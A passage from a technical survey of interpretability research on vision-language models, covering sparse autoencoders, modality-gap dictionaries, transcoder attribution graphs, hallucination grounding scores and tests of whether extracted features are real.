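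So a dictionary for CLIP's embeddings doesn't have to be split, but the guarantee is weak. The construction adds one direction for every training pair. Kaushik and colleagues trained on CC3M, a dataset of about three million captioned images from the web, so a dictionary of 8,192 directions would grow to about three million. A direction added for a single pair may not represent any concept. The guaranteed overlap can also be tiny. If both embeddings use 32 equally active features, the proof only guarantees that the inner product of their activations is at least c/1,024.

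Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, blame the geometry of the embeddings. They trained one SAE on image embeddings and another on text embeddings. For each of 65 object categories in COCO, they picked the image feature that best distinguished photographs with the object from those without it, and the text feature that did the same for captions. If CLIP represented an object the same way in both modalities, the two features would have the same direction. Their mean cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) was 0.511.

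A distance of 0.511 corresponds to a cosine similarity of ρ = 0.489, or an angle of about 61°. Suppose an SAE uses one shared direction for both features. The best choice is midway between them, about 30° from each. For a feature of length 1, the shared direction then captures (1 + ρ)/2 = 74% of the squared length and misses

(1 − ρ)/2 = (1 − 0.489)/2 ≈ 26%

The missing share is always half the cosine distance, so 26% is also the average over the 65 categories, however much the distances vary. Two separate directions would miss nothing, so an SAE trained only to reconstruct its inputs will use two if it has room for them. Lee and colleagues prove this for very sparse activations and a dictionary with at least twice as many features as concepts. A smaller dictionary has to merge some directions, and it tends to merge those separated by small angles, which may belong to different concepts.

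The distance of 0.511 may overstate the difference, because the two features being compared may not represent the same concept. The best image feature for "oven" might respond to kitchens in general, while the best text feature responds to the word "oven". Lee and colleagues separately compared features that tend to be active together. The mean distance was 0.56 between image and text features, compared with about 0.17 between features from two SAEs trained on the same modality. But for the 4% of image–text pairs whose features were most reproducible between training runs, the mean distance was about 0.27, and a shared direction would miss only about 14%. Directions do seem to differ between modalities, though perhaps by less than 0.511 for the most reproducible features.

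Lee and colleagues suggest that CLIP's training may align common concepts better than rare ones, since common concepts contribute more to the similarity of matching pairs. They also prove that if an image and its caption contain exactly the same concepts in the same amounts, a modality gap implies that at least one concept has different directions in image and text embeddings. But most captions leave out much of what a photograph shows, which would create a gap even if every shared concept had a single direction.

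The two explanations are compatible. In Kaushik and colleagues' construction with ρ = 0.489, the text direction is 0.489 times the image direction plus 0.872 times a new direction at right angles to it. Reconstruction is then perfect and the image and text share a feature, but the text needs two active features for one concept. A TopK SAE allows only K active features per input, and a separate text direction would use only one. The different directions therefore create a conflict between sharing features and reconstructing inputs within this limit, and an objective that rewards only reconstruction favours separate image and text features.

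### Removing the single-modality features

Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, treat the split as a sign that the space contains two kinds of information. They assume that a concept shared by images and text should have the same average squared activation in both, which they call its energy. To encourage this, they subtract a small reward from the SAE's usual loss:

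loss = reconstruction loss − β × (average cosine similarity between the feature activations of an image and those of its caption)

The weight β is about 0.0001, too small to change reconstruction quality. On CLIP and five similar models, the resulting shared features accounted for the entire similarity between images and their captions. The single-modality features accounted for the modality gap, and a few very active ones worked like a constant offset for each modality. Deleting the single-modality features closed the gap without harming performance. Most earlier attempts to close the gap, which shifted the average embeddings together or removed a few coordinates, had made the embeddings worse at matching images with text.

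This matches the algebra for a single concept. The new text direction is at right angles to the image direction, so it adds nothing to the similarity, all of which (0.489) comes from the shared part. Lee and colleagues measure the angle between the two whole directions, while Dhimoïla and colleagues separate the shared part from the rest.

Dhimoïla and colleagues also tested their loss on artificial data with known features. When shared concepts had identical directions in both modalities, the loss raised the SAE's accuracy at recovering when each feature was active from 0.29 to 0.52. When the directions differed, accuracy was about 0.82 with or without the loss, so the loss didn't create false shared features. Strangely, the ordinary SAE did worst when the directions were identical, the case in which one SAE for both modalities worked best on Lee and colleagues' artificial data. The two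 groups generated their data differently and used different SAEs and measures, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they show how much such tests depend on the set-up.

Some single-modality features may be useful. Yan and colleagues found image-dominated features in CLIP for repeating patterns and ocean blue, and text-dominated ones for happy couples and strong emotion, as expressed by the word "terrifying" or exclamation marks. Few captions describe a fabric's weave, so a feature for it would be hard to share between images and text. *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment* argues on these grounds that modality gaps are an asset, but its ablation gives only modest support. Removing 426 image-dominated coordinates from CLIP's embeddings lowered image classification accuracy from 77.6% to 75.0%, while removing 426 random ones lowered it to 75.7%.

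### Group-sparse autoencoders

Kaushik and colleagues' remedy trains one SAE on matching pairs and charges less when an image and its caption use the same features. For an image embedding x with activations z, and a caption embedding y with activations w, the loss is

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ Σᵢ √(zᵢ² + wᵢ²)

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors, and the third is the group-sparse penalty, weighted by λ. If the image activates feature 1 and the caption activates feature 2, each with a value of 1, the penalty sum is 1 + 1 = 2. If both activate feature 1, it is √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41.

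Kaushik and colleagues also hide a random 20% of features at each training step, the same ones for an image and its caption, so TopK chooses from the same remaining features for both. Hiding features lets rarely used ones become active, which reduces the number of dead features (those that are never active). The SAE also learns a separate offset for each modality and subtracts it before extracting features, so the dictionary doesn't need to represent a constant difference between image and text embeddings.

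The next table gives the number of features that were active for at least one image and at least one caption.

| Model | Dictionary size | Ordinary SAE | Group-sparse | Group-sparse with masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 8,192 | 5,364 | 6,987 | 6,909 |
| SigLIP2 | 12,288 | 3,206 | 6,584 | 6,972 |
| AIMv2 | 12,288 | 2,152 | 3,572 | 3,910 |

Part of the increase comes from reviving dead features, whose number fell from 5,258 to 1,875 for SigLIP2. The cross-modal monosemanticity scores also rose, so the newly shared features weren't just active at random.

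Another test classifies each image by comparing its feature activations with those of the class names, instead of comparing their CLIP embeddings. This is impossible if the dictionary is completely split. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, accuracy rose from 66% with the ordinary SAE to 84% with the group-sparse loss and masking, compared with 92% for CLIP's embeddings. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, it rose from 30% to 37%, still far below CLIP's 69%. The method also worked for CLAP, the counterpart of CLIP for sound and text. Accuracy at naming the genre of a piece of music rose from 38% to 67%, close to CLAP's 71%.

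The penalty has to be strong enough to outweigh the loss in reconstruction but not so strong that it switches features off. Lee and colleagues worked this out for a single concept. If its activation is always 1 and ρ is 0.489, using separate directions gives a total loss of 2λ. Sharing one direction gives 0.511 in reconstruction error plus a penalty of 1.22λ, so sharing has the lower loss only if λ is above about 0.66. Above about 1.22, leaving the concept out altogether gives the lowest loss. These thresholds don't carry over directly to a real SAE, which has many active features for each input. But in Lee and colleagues' artificial data, too large a λ harmed both reconstruction and alignment.

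### Matching pursuit

A TopK SAE scores all its features at once, so several features that describe the same aspect of an input can fill the K places. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, replaced this step with matching pursuit, an older algorithm from signal processing that picks one feature at a time:

1. Start with the whole embedding as the remainder.
2. Find the direction that best matches the remainder.
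3. Add that direction, in the matching amount, to the reconstruction, and subtract it from the remainder.
4. Repeat from step 2.

As a toy example, let an embedding be (3, 2), where the first number measures how photograph-like the input is and the second how dog-like. The dictionary has three directions: (1, 0) for "photograph", (0.96, 0.28) for "outdoor photograph" and (0, 1) for "dog". Their scores are 3, 3.44 and 2. If K is 2, TopK keeps the two photograph features and drops the dog feature. Matching pursuit also starts with "outdoor photograph", but subtracting it leaves a remainder of about (−0.30, 1.04). The dog feature now has the highest score, so matching pursuit picks it next.

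Costa and colleagues think this is why their SAE finds more shared features. Once the first steps have accounted for what is specific to images or to text, the remainder is mostly content they share. When they trained the SAE on COCO images and captions, its features' modality scores were spread much more evenly between 0 and 1 than those of ordinary SAEs, with many near the middle. This held for CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2. With the same number of active features, their SAE also reconstructed image embeddings more accurately than other SAEs.

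Unlike the group-sparse method, matching pursuit doesn't need matching image-text pairs. However, it has to select features one at a time, while TopK selects them all in one pass. It can't revise a bad early choice, and Costa and colleagues warn that strong noise may mislead it. The directions in its dictionary also overlap more than those of an ordinary SAE, although the ones it selects for any one input overlap less. Costa and colleagues present the method as a tool for studying representations, not as a superior SAE. Their evidence for shared features is the spread of modality scores, which doesn't show whether a feature means the same thing in both modalities.

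### Separate dictionaries, matched afterwards

Lee and colleagues' own remedy keeps the two directions. They train one SAE on images and another on text, then use matching images and captions to compute the correlation between the activations of each image feature and each text feature. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing of features with the highest total correlation.

The matching with the highest total doesn't always pair each feature with its best partner. For example, the image features might be "dog" and "puppy" and the text features A and B.

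| | Text feature A | Text feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Image feature "dog" | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Image feature "puppy" | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Pairing "dog" with A, its best match, leaves "puppy" with B, for a total of 0.9. The Hungarian method pairs "dog" with B and "puppy" with A, for a total of 1.3.

The pairing only renumbers the text features, so it doesn't affect reconstruction. Lee and colleagues compared pairing with the other methods on CLIP embeddings, using the same total number of parameters for each method. In the table, retrieval is the percentage of searches among COCO images and captions in which a correct match came first. The last column shows how many of the 65 object categories had a best image feature and a best text feature that were the same feature or formed a pair.

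| Method | Reconstruction error | Image-to-text retrieval | Text-to-image retrieval | ImageNet accuracy | Categories matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One SAE for both | 0.090 | 6.1% | 3.4% | 15.7% | 16 |
| With Dhimoïla and colleagues' loss | 0.091 | 4.7% | 2.7% | 13.0% | 18 |
| With the group-sparse loss | 0.105 | 7.1% | 4.3% | 26.6% | 5 |
| Separate SAEs, not paired | 0.089 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | – |
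| Separate SAEs, paired | 0.089 | 16.0% | 11.4% | 25.1% | 29 |

Pairing more than doubled retrieval without worsening reconstruction. The group-sparse loss did slightly better on ImageNet, but it increased the reconstruction error by 17% and matched only five categories. Lee and colleagues don't explain why it matched so few. The loss may make many features active for both modalities without making any one of them the best detector of a particular object in both. If so, the number of shared features is a poor guide to how well a dictionary represents shared concepts.

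The comparison is not entirely fair to the other methods. Lee and colleagues describe adding the group-sparse loss but not the masking that goes with it. They also added to a TopK SAE a loss that Dhimoïla and colleagues designed for matching pursuit. Matching pursuit itself isn't in the table, so it has no retrieval results to compare.

The advantage of pairing also shrinks in other settings. With 64 active features instead of 32, the group-sparse loss and pairing scored about the same on image-to-text retrieval (11.8% and 11.2%, respectively). On a larger model, OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, pairing scored 27.4% on that task and a single ordinary SAE scored 26.5%. On ImageNet, pairing scored 42.4% with this model, lower than the single SAE (50.9%) and the group-sparse loss (53.9%).

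With separate dictionaries, images and text share no features, so every concept needs two directions. Each image feature is also paired with a text feature even when none is suitable, so a feature for fabric texture may be paired with an unrelated word. Only 29 of the 65 categories matched. The pairs are still useful for steering. Lee and colleagues picked the text feature for an object, such as an elephant, and added the direction of the paired image feature to the embeddings of photographs without that object. Searches with the altered embeddings found pictures of the object more reliably than with the other methods.

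When Lee and colleagues replaced the one-to-one pairing with a rotation that mixes features together, image-to-text retrieval rose from 18.7% to 25.5% in a single run. The one-to-one pairing is still better for interpretation, because researchers can't tell which text feature corresponds to a given image feature once many text features are mixed together.

### Avoiding the split from the start

Researchers can also change the model instead of repairing the dictionary. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) trains CLIP to produce sparse embeddings whose coordinates serve as features, so no SAE is needed. Most of these features were active for both images and text, and the images that activated a given feature were more similar to each other than those that activated a feature from publicly available SAEs for CLIP. This approach requires training a new model, so it can't be used to explain one that people already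 use.

Another option is to fix the vocabulary in advance. *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues, 2026) describes each image as a weighted combination of the text embeddings of known words, so every feature has a name from the start. Because of the modality gap, text directions can't reconstruct an image embedding exactly. The paper's method, GRACE, therefore learns a rotation that moves the word embeddings towards the image embeddings, and trains the combinations to preserve how similar the images are to one another rather than to reconstruct each embedding exactly. It can describe an image only with the words in its vocabulary, which is a problem for textures and other visual patterns that have no common name.

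## How do models that write text about images represent and combine the two?

Unlike CLIP, models such as LLaVA, Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3 pass visual tokens and word tokens through the same layers of a language model. Researchers can train one SAE on both kinds of token at any layer, see which patches and words activate each feature, and trace how a picture's features lead the model to write a particular word.

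### Shared features at different depths

Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025), in *Line of Sight*, trained SAEs at five layers of LLaVA-Next, from layer 8 to layer 24. They used activations from 1.2 million captioned images and mixed visual tokens and word tokens in each batch. For a sample of features, human raters separately described the images and the texts that activated each feature. A feature counted as multimodal if the two descriptions matched. The share of multimodal features rose with depth, as did the share of multimodal neurons. The SAE features were only slightly easier to interpret than the neurons.

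Deeper layers may have more shared features, but the model seems to use its visual tokens mainly in earlier layers. To steer the model, Rajaram and colleagues took the average activations for two classes of image, subtracted one from the other and added the difference to every visual token of a new picture. Steering worked best in the early layers. When they steered a photograph of hay bales towards "pizza", the model described a picnic but kept the outdoor setting. Setting all the visual tokens to zero in early layers ruined the model's descriptions, but doing so after layer 12 made little difference. The score measured only whether the text was coherent, so it could not detect a coherent description of the wrong picture, which weakens this second result as evidence.

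Directions taken from class names steered the pictures no better than random directions. Krojer and colleagues had found that visual tokens often lie close to the vectors of words that fit the image, but that closeness doesn't make a visual token interchangeable with a word's vector.

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, asked LLaVA 1.5 to define an object, such as a clock, and then to describe a photograph of one. For nearly every object they examined, many of the same middle-layer features were among the most active 1% both times, a result they call preliminary. The overlap may partly come from both answers discussing the same object, because they took the second set of features from the model's answer, not from the visual tokens.

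Qwen2.5-VL-7B doesn't show the same rise with depth. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, trained ordinary SAEs at four of its layers and had a language model label each feature twice, once from images and once from texts. Their figures imply that the two labels agreed for 23% of labelled features at layer 5, 25% at layer 10, 22% at layer 15 and 20% at layer 20. The results could differ from those of Rajaram and colleagues because of the model, the SAEs or the use of automatic labels instead of human raters.

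The number of shared features also depends on how "shared" is defined. Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, examined the first 5,000 of 131,072 features at layer 24 of an 8-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT. They classed 2,291 as textual, 470 as visual and 132 as multimodal, and the rest had no clear concept. A multimodal feature needed an image label and a text label with a similarity above 0.8. Of the 249 features in this comparison, 223 would have been multimodal at a threshold of 0.7, but only 23 at 0.9.

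### A structured autoencoder

An ordinary SAE processes each image patch separately, so a feature can be active on scattered parts of a picture that have little in common. In one of Liao and colleagues' examples, a feature for a park bench was also active on the grass. Their structured SAE adds two penalties that encourage each feature to cover one coherent region.

The method first finds the regions. It averages the model's attention weights over all layers and treats two patches as close if they attend strongly to each other. It then multiplies this attention distance by the patches' distance on the image grid, raised to the power 0.02. Both distances run from 0 to 1. The small exponent keeps the grid distance from dominating. At the same attention distance, a patch ten times nearer on the grid gets a total distance only about 4.5% shorter. A clustering algorithm then starts with single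 patches and repeatedly merges the closest groups.

For each region g and feature j, let s_gj be the square root of the sum of the feature's squared activations over the patches in that region. With G regions and N features, the penalties are

exclusive sparsity = (1/N) Σⱼ (Σ_g s_gj)²

group sparsity = (1/G) Σ_g Σⱼ s_gj

The SAE's loss is its usual reconstruction loss plus a weighted sum of the penalties. Liao and colleagues count every active feature as 1 when calculating the penalties, whatever its strength, so the penalties affect where features are active without shrinking their values.

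Suppose the beach photograph has two regions, dog and sand, with four patches each, and every patch activates one feature. A feature that covers a whole region has s = √4 = 2 in that region. The table leaves out the constants 1/N and 1/G.

| Features | Exclusive sparsity | Group sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| One feature for both regions | (2 + 2)² = 16 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| One feature for each region | 2² + 2² = 8 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
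| A different feature for each patch | 8 × 1² = 8 | 8 × 1 = 8 |

Exclusive sparsity discourages a feature from spreading over several regions, and group sparsity discourages a region from using many features. Only the middle row has the lowest value for both. A drawback of the exclusive penalty is that it discourages using a single feature for a colour or texture that occurs in several regions.

Liao and colleagues scored how well each feature's active patches overlapped with its best-matching region, with 1 being a perfect match. At layer 15, the average score rose from 0.516 with the ordinary SAE to 0.594 with the structured one. The structured SAE still explained more than 99% of the variance in the activations, and it used 180 to 215 active features per token instead of 256. But the regions in this test came from the same clustering that the penalties used, so the result mainly shows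 that the training did what it was designed to do. Comparing the patches with object outlines drawn by people would have been a more independent test.

Testing the penalties separately showed that exclusive sparsity produced the whole improvement in overlap.

| Penalties | Overlap with regions | Agreement between patches in a region |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.524 | 0.199 |
| Exclusive only | 0.568 | 0.080 |
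| Group only | 0.522 | 0.211 |
| Both | 0.555 | 0.153 |

The last column measures the extent to which patches in the same region activate the same features. Group sparsity recovered some of the agreement lost with exclusive sparsity, but agreement was still lower with both penalties than in the ordinary SAE.

For features of the ordinary SAE at layer 15 that had labels in both modalities, the monosemanticity score was 0.492 for images and 0.869 for text. Liao and colleagues conclude that coherent visual features are harder to learn, but the separate encoder used to compute the scores may also give higher similarities to pairs of texts than to pairs of image regions. The structured SAE raised the scores to 0.518 for images and 0.881 for text, even though its penalties apply only to image patches.

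At the same time, many features stopped being shared. At layer 15, the proportion labelled only for images rose from 27% to 58%, and the monosemanticity of these features fell from 0.479 to 0.441. Among features with labels in both modalities, the share whose labels matched rose from 32% to 35%, but far fewer features had both, so those with matching labels fell from 22% to 14% of all labelled features. This last share rose only at layer 5, from 23% to 24%.

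### Automatic labels and their errors

Most of these results depend on labels that other models wrote. Researchers usually collect the images that activate a feature most, black out the patches where it is inactive, and ask a large vision-language model what the remaining pieces have in common. For text, they mark the active words instead.

Because isolated patches are hard to recognise, Liao and colleagues split the labelling between two models. One describes each masked image, and a second, text-only model looks for what the descriptions share. At layer 5, this method labelled 98.8% of features, compared with 66.4% when a single model did both steps. For a feature that responded to Big Ben, the two-model method produced the image label "tall ornate clock tower with pointed spire", while the single model found nothing in common.

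Feature labels are not always correct. Liao and colleagues present one feature as a visual feature for pugs, but a footnote gives its text label as the word "umpire". Another, which they present as a text feature for Pomeranians, has an image label about an urban skyline. Each feature may respond to two unrelated things, or one of its labels may be wrong.

The choice of examples can also make a feature look more specific than it is. Liao and colleagues rank images by the feature's activation multiplied by its overlap with a region, to filter out noise. Of the three images they show for a feature labelled as rice, the feature activates most strongly on one of a shelf whose background is similar in colour to rice. The ranking puts that image last, although the feature may partly respond to the colour.

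Lanza and colleagues tried to improve feature labels by giving the labelling model the question and answer that came with each image, as well as the image itself. They then used CLIP to rank all the labels by how well they fitted a feature's images. The feature's own label came first 45% of the time, compared with 15% for an earlier method that used only the images, and it was in the top five 79% of the time, compared with 31%. Some of this gain may come from the test, because the new method produced about 600 labels for visual and multimodal features, against 1,391 for the earlier one, so each label probably had fewer competitors. In a second test, the team sorted the labels into six broad categories, such as object, colour and texture, and used CLIP to score how well the category fitted the images. The average score was almost the same for both methods (22.0 and 20.8).

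### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An SAE lists the features at one layer but doesn't show how they produce the features at the next. A transcoder is a similar network that imitates a step of the model's computation. It receives the input x of an MLP block, the part of a layer that processes one token at a time, and learns to predict the block's output:

z = TopK(ReLU(Ex + b))

ŷ = Dz + c

loss = ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖²

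The symbols mean the same as in the SAE, except that b and c are separate learned offsets. The rows of E are the directions the features read from, and the columns of D are the directions they write to. ReLU sets negative values to zero.

Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, trained one transcoder for each of the 34 layers of Gemma-3-4b-it's language model, with 48 active features per token. Substituting them for the MLP blocks gives a replacement model whose MLP computations all run through these features. To trace an answer, Yang and colleagues run one input and hold the attention weights and other nonlinear parts fixed at the values they took on that input. The effect of each feature on later ones is then linear, and the attribution from a source feature s to a target feature t is

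A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the source's activation and w(s→t) is the connection weight. This weight measures how strongly the direction that s writes to, after passing through the layers in between, lines up with the direction that t reads from.

In a made-up example, three features feed a "Mars" feature.

| Source feature | Activation | Weight | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planet | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
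| Reddish surface | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Rings | 1 | −0.7 | −0.7 |

The attributions add up to the Mars feature's input, 2.5. Repeating the calculation for every active feature gives an attribution graph, which links the visual tokens and words at the bottom to the possible next words at the top. The transcoders imitate the MLPs imperfectly, so the graph also contains error nodes for the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's.

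Yang and colleagues then remove weak connections, look at the inputs that activate the remaining features, and group features with similar roles by hand. The simplified graph is called a circuit. Computing a graph takes about 20 minutes on one H100 graphics processor, and collecting examples for its roughly 1,000 features takes about 20 hours.

### From a picture of Mars to the word "Mars"

In one case, Yang and colleagues gave the model a picture of Mars and the words "This is the planet", which the model completed with "Mars". In the circuit they traced, the visual tokens first activate general visual features, including one for planets of any kind. These feed into more specific visual features, which lead to a feature that responds to both the appearance and the name of Mars. That feature contributes most to the output "Mars".

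In a side branch of the circuit, the planet features activate others for rockets and space shuttles, although the picture contains neither. A picture of a sea otter similarly activated a feature for sea lions, which look like sea otters. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that the language model keeps a partly separate visual representation even in its deep layers. Features that combined appearance and meaning mostly emerged around layer 20, which fits the rise with depth in LLaVA-Next, though some features for numbers seemed to combine them earlier.

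To test the circuit, Yang and colleagues traced a second one for a picture of Earth. Then, in the middle layers for the Mars picture, they suppressed the visual features and activated the corresponding Earth features. The later features and the final answer changed to ones related to Earth. This shows that the visual features can determine the answer, which they could not establish from the graph alone. It doesn't confirm every link in the graph, because the Earth features could also have affected the output by other routes. They also ran the intervention on the replacement model and judged the results by inspection, without reporting a success rate over many pictures.

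### Which patches support a word

In *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026) compared transcoders with SAEs on the same Gemma model. Both had 40,960 features per layer and approximated the MLP outputs about equally well, leaving around 5% of the variance unexplained. For a noun or adjective in a caption, Damianos and colleagues multiplied each feature's activation by its estimated effect on that word's score and summed the results for each image patch. They then removed the ten patches with the highest totals.

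In the paper's examples, the patches chosen with transcoders matched the word better, and removing them lowered the word's probability more. The paper shows individual pictures and gives no averages, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

Damianos and colleagues also paired pictures with questions that can be answered without them, such as "What is the capital of France?". Removing the top-ranked patches had almost no effect, but this is a weak test of the method, because removing any patches should make little difference if the model isn't using the picture. The traced circuits are more informative. They had almost no connections from the visual tokens to the answer, and a method that attributed answers to images indiscriminately would have found some.

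Only 4 of the 40,960 features were active for just one word token, and about half were active for 21 to 100. Damianos and colleagues conclude that the features aren't monosemantic, but counting tokens exaggerates the problem, because a feature for dogs should be active for "dog", "puppy" and "terrier". It is harder to argue that the 45 features active for all 2,413 tokens are monosemantic.

### What the tracing leaves out

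These models combine images and text through attention, but attribution graphs treat the attention weights as fixed. A graph can show that a planet feature on an image patch contributed to the word "Mars", but not why the model attended to that patch.

The graph starts with the visual tokens that the image encoder produces, so it also leaves out the encoder itself. Yang and colleagues used the encoder's attention maps to work out which part of the image each token represents, but they report that these maps sometimes missed the relevant region.

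Features cannot explain any part of the answer that passes through an error node. Small errors can also add up over 34 layers, so the replacement model may behave differently from the original. Because each layer has its own transcoder, the transcoders can represent the same visual concept many times. Yang and colleagues often found near-duplicate features, which they had to group by judgement. They also studied only one model.

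Even a clearly labelled feature may have an uncertain role. When the model solved 1 + 2 from a picture, features for "3" were active in the middle layers. Yang and colleagues could not easily tell whether these features helped compute the answer or only represented it after the model had found it.

### Six fingers and missing objects

Vision-language models often hallucinate, describing things the image doesn't show. Yang and colleagues traced a well-known case in which a model, given a picture of a hand with six fingers, counts five. The circuit ran from a visual feature for hands to features for the number five and then to the output. The model scored "6" no higher than unrelated digits such as 7 and 1. Yang and colleagues found no feature in the graph for six objects, although a different picture had activated a feature for groups of three.

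They suggest the image encoder may represent the sixth finger too weakly, or the language model may ignore it. The graph isn't enough to tell which is right, because it doesn't include the encoder, and a feature can be missing from it because the transcoder never learned that feature. A probe trained to count fingers from the visual tokens could help distinguish the two explanations.

Damianos and colleagues looked for general signs of hallucination in the shape of the circuits. They traced 150 answers to questions about images, of which GPT-5 had labelled 50 correct and 100 hallucinated. In hallucinated answers, the traced paths covered a slightly shorter distance along the token sequence (64 positions on average, against 70), and activation was slightly more concentrated in a few features. A classifier based on five such measurements reached an AUC of 0.68. Random guessing scored 0.55 in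 the same evaluation instead of the expected 0.5, which suggests that results from a sample of this size are noisy.

Shared features offer a more direct check, because a response about a surfboard should activate features that the picture also activates. Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a training signal in *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*. They first found that, while ordinary SAEs tend to produce a split dictionary on CLIP, about 93% of their features on LLaVA-1.5-7B were active for both images and text. However, the images and texts that activated the same LLaVA feature often had little to do with each other.

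Their modality-aware SAE divides its dictionary into three banks. Visual tokens can't activate the text bank, word tokens can't activate the image bank, and both can activate the shared bank, which holds 40% of the features. Each token activates up to 27 features from its own bank and 37 from the shared one. An extra loss applies only to the shared bank:

alignment loss = average of (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + λ × average of Cᵢⱼ² for i ≠ j

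Cᵢⱼ is the correlation, across training examples, between feature i's activation on images and feature j's activation on the accompanying text. The first term therefore encourages each feature to be active on an image and its text together, and the second discourages features from duplicating each other. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the shared bank had a cross-modal monosemanticity score of 0.239. The ordinary SAE and Kaushik and colleagues' group-sparse SAE both scored about 0.19 when Liang and colleagues limited each to the same number of features.

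A response's grounding score is the share of its active shared features that the image also activates. If a response activates 40 shared features and 30 of them are active on at least one visual token, the score is 0.75. The same calculation works for single words. In one picture, "boys" and "surfboard" had strong support from the image, while a hallucinated "bottle" had much less. Over 500 COCO images, real objects had significantly more support than hallucinated ones in all three models that Liang and colleagues tested.

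They used the score to choose the better of two responses to the same prompt, then trained each model to favour the chosen responses. Developers often have another AI model make this choice, but Liang and colleagues showed that such judges reward style. Adding filler and cautious phrases such as "appears to be" to 96 responses, without changing their claims about the image, raised all three judges' scores. A model trained on a judge's choices used 2.3 times as many cautious phrases as before.

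The next table compares training on the judge's choices with training on the grounding score. The second column shows whether the training responses came from a pool of other models or from the model itself. The hallucination columns give the percentage of image descriptions that mention at least one object that isn't in the image, measured on the Object HalBench benchmark. Coverage is the percentage of the objects in an image that the model mentions, measured on the AMBER benchmark.

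| Model | Responses from | Hallucination, judge | Hallucination, grounding | Coverage, judge | Coverage, grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Other models | 43.7% | 18.7% | 54.3% | 48.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Itself | 42.3% | 23.0% | 50.8% | 51.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Other models | 41.3% | 26.7% | 54.8% | 49.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Itself | 37.0% | 25.3% | 50.8% | 52.4% |
| InternVL3-8B | Other models | 30.3% | 21.0% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
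| InternVL3-8B | Itself | 29.3% | 19.3% | 70.8% | 71.1% |

Before this training, the three models hallucinated in 52.7%, 50.7% and 27.0% of descriptions. The largest reduction, to 18.7%, is partly misleading, because the model also mentioned fewer of the objects that were there. For this model, the grounding score had ranked the shorter response higher in 76% of the pairs from other models, so the training also trained it to write shorter descriptions. When the model generated the responses itself, their lengths were more similar. Hallucinations still fell well below the level with the judge, and coverage was slightly higher. These rows are the best evidence that the features helped.

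Removing the image and text banks while keeping the same score raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate from 23.0% to 42.3%, the same as with the judge. The benefit therefore depended on keeping style and other patterns specific to one modality out of the shared features.

The grounding score is lenient, since one active visual token anywhere in the image is enough to support a feature. Liang and colleagues tested it mainly on missing objects and left errors about attributes, relations and background knowledge to future work. The score also compares a response with the model's own representation of the image, so if the encoder gives a six-fingered hand the same features as an ordinary one, the wrong answer "five" will look well grounded.

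## How can we tell whether an extracted feature is real?

Liang and colleagues' grounding score can be no more reliable than the features it counts. An SAE returns thousands of directions for any set of activations, and an automated labeller can produce a label for most of them. A feature is real if the pattern it captures comes from the model, rather than from the SAE or the choice of inputs, and if its label is correct. A real feature may still have no effect on the output, because activations can contain information that the model doesn't use.

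*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain that predicted emotional situations, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. Heatmaps, probes, SAEs and even causal methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The paper therefore recommends that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against specific alternatives.

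### Reconstruction error

A low reconstruction error shows that a dictionary keeps most of the information in the activations. Many different dictionaries can achieve this, so a low error is only weak evidence that the model itself uses a given dictionary's directions.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from known features. Each activation was a list of 100 numbers, the sum of about 20 of 3,200 features. They trained four kinds of SAE on this data and gave each the correct dictionary size and average number of active features. When some features were far more common than others, as in real models, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but the TopK SAE found 43% of the true features and the other three found only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

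When every feature was equally common, the TopK SAE found 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, a variant that fixes the number of active features only on average over a batch of inputs, found 3 of the 3,200 but still explained about two-thirds of the variance.

The data contained no noise, so the true features could in principle have explained nearly all of the variance, and 71% is not an especially good fit. Liao and colleagues' SAEs on Qwen2.5-VL explained more than 99%. The experiment shows that the wrong features can produce a fairly good reconstruction, but not whether they can produce an excellent one.

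### Agreement with human labels

A feature that people can label is active on inputs that have something in common. Monosemanticity scores measure how much these inputs have in common without describing it in words. In the usual test that does use words, a language model reads the passages that activate a feature most and writes a short description. A second model then uses the description to guess which of 100 new passages activate the feature. Half of them do, so random guessing scores 0.5.

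Korznikov and colleagues checked whether this and other common tests can tell a trained dictionary from a random one. They trained SAEs on the language model Gemma-2-2B. In some, they fixed the directions at random values, so training could change only when each direction was active. In others, each direction could move, as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more.

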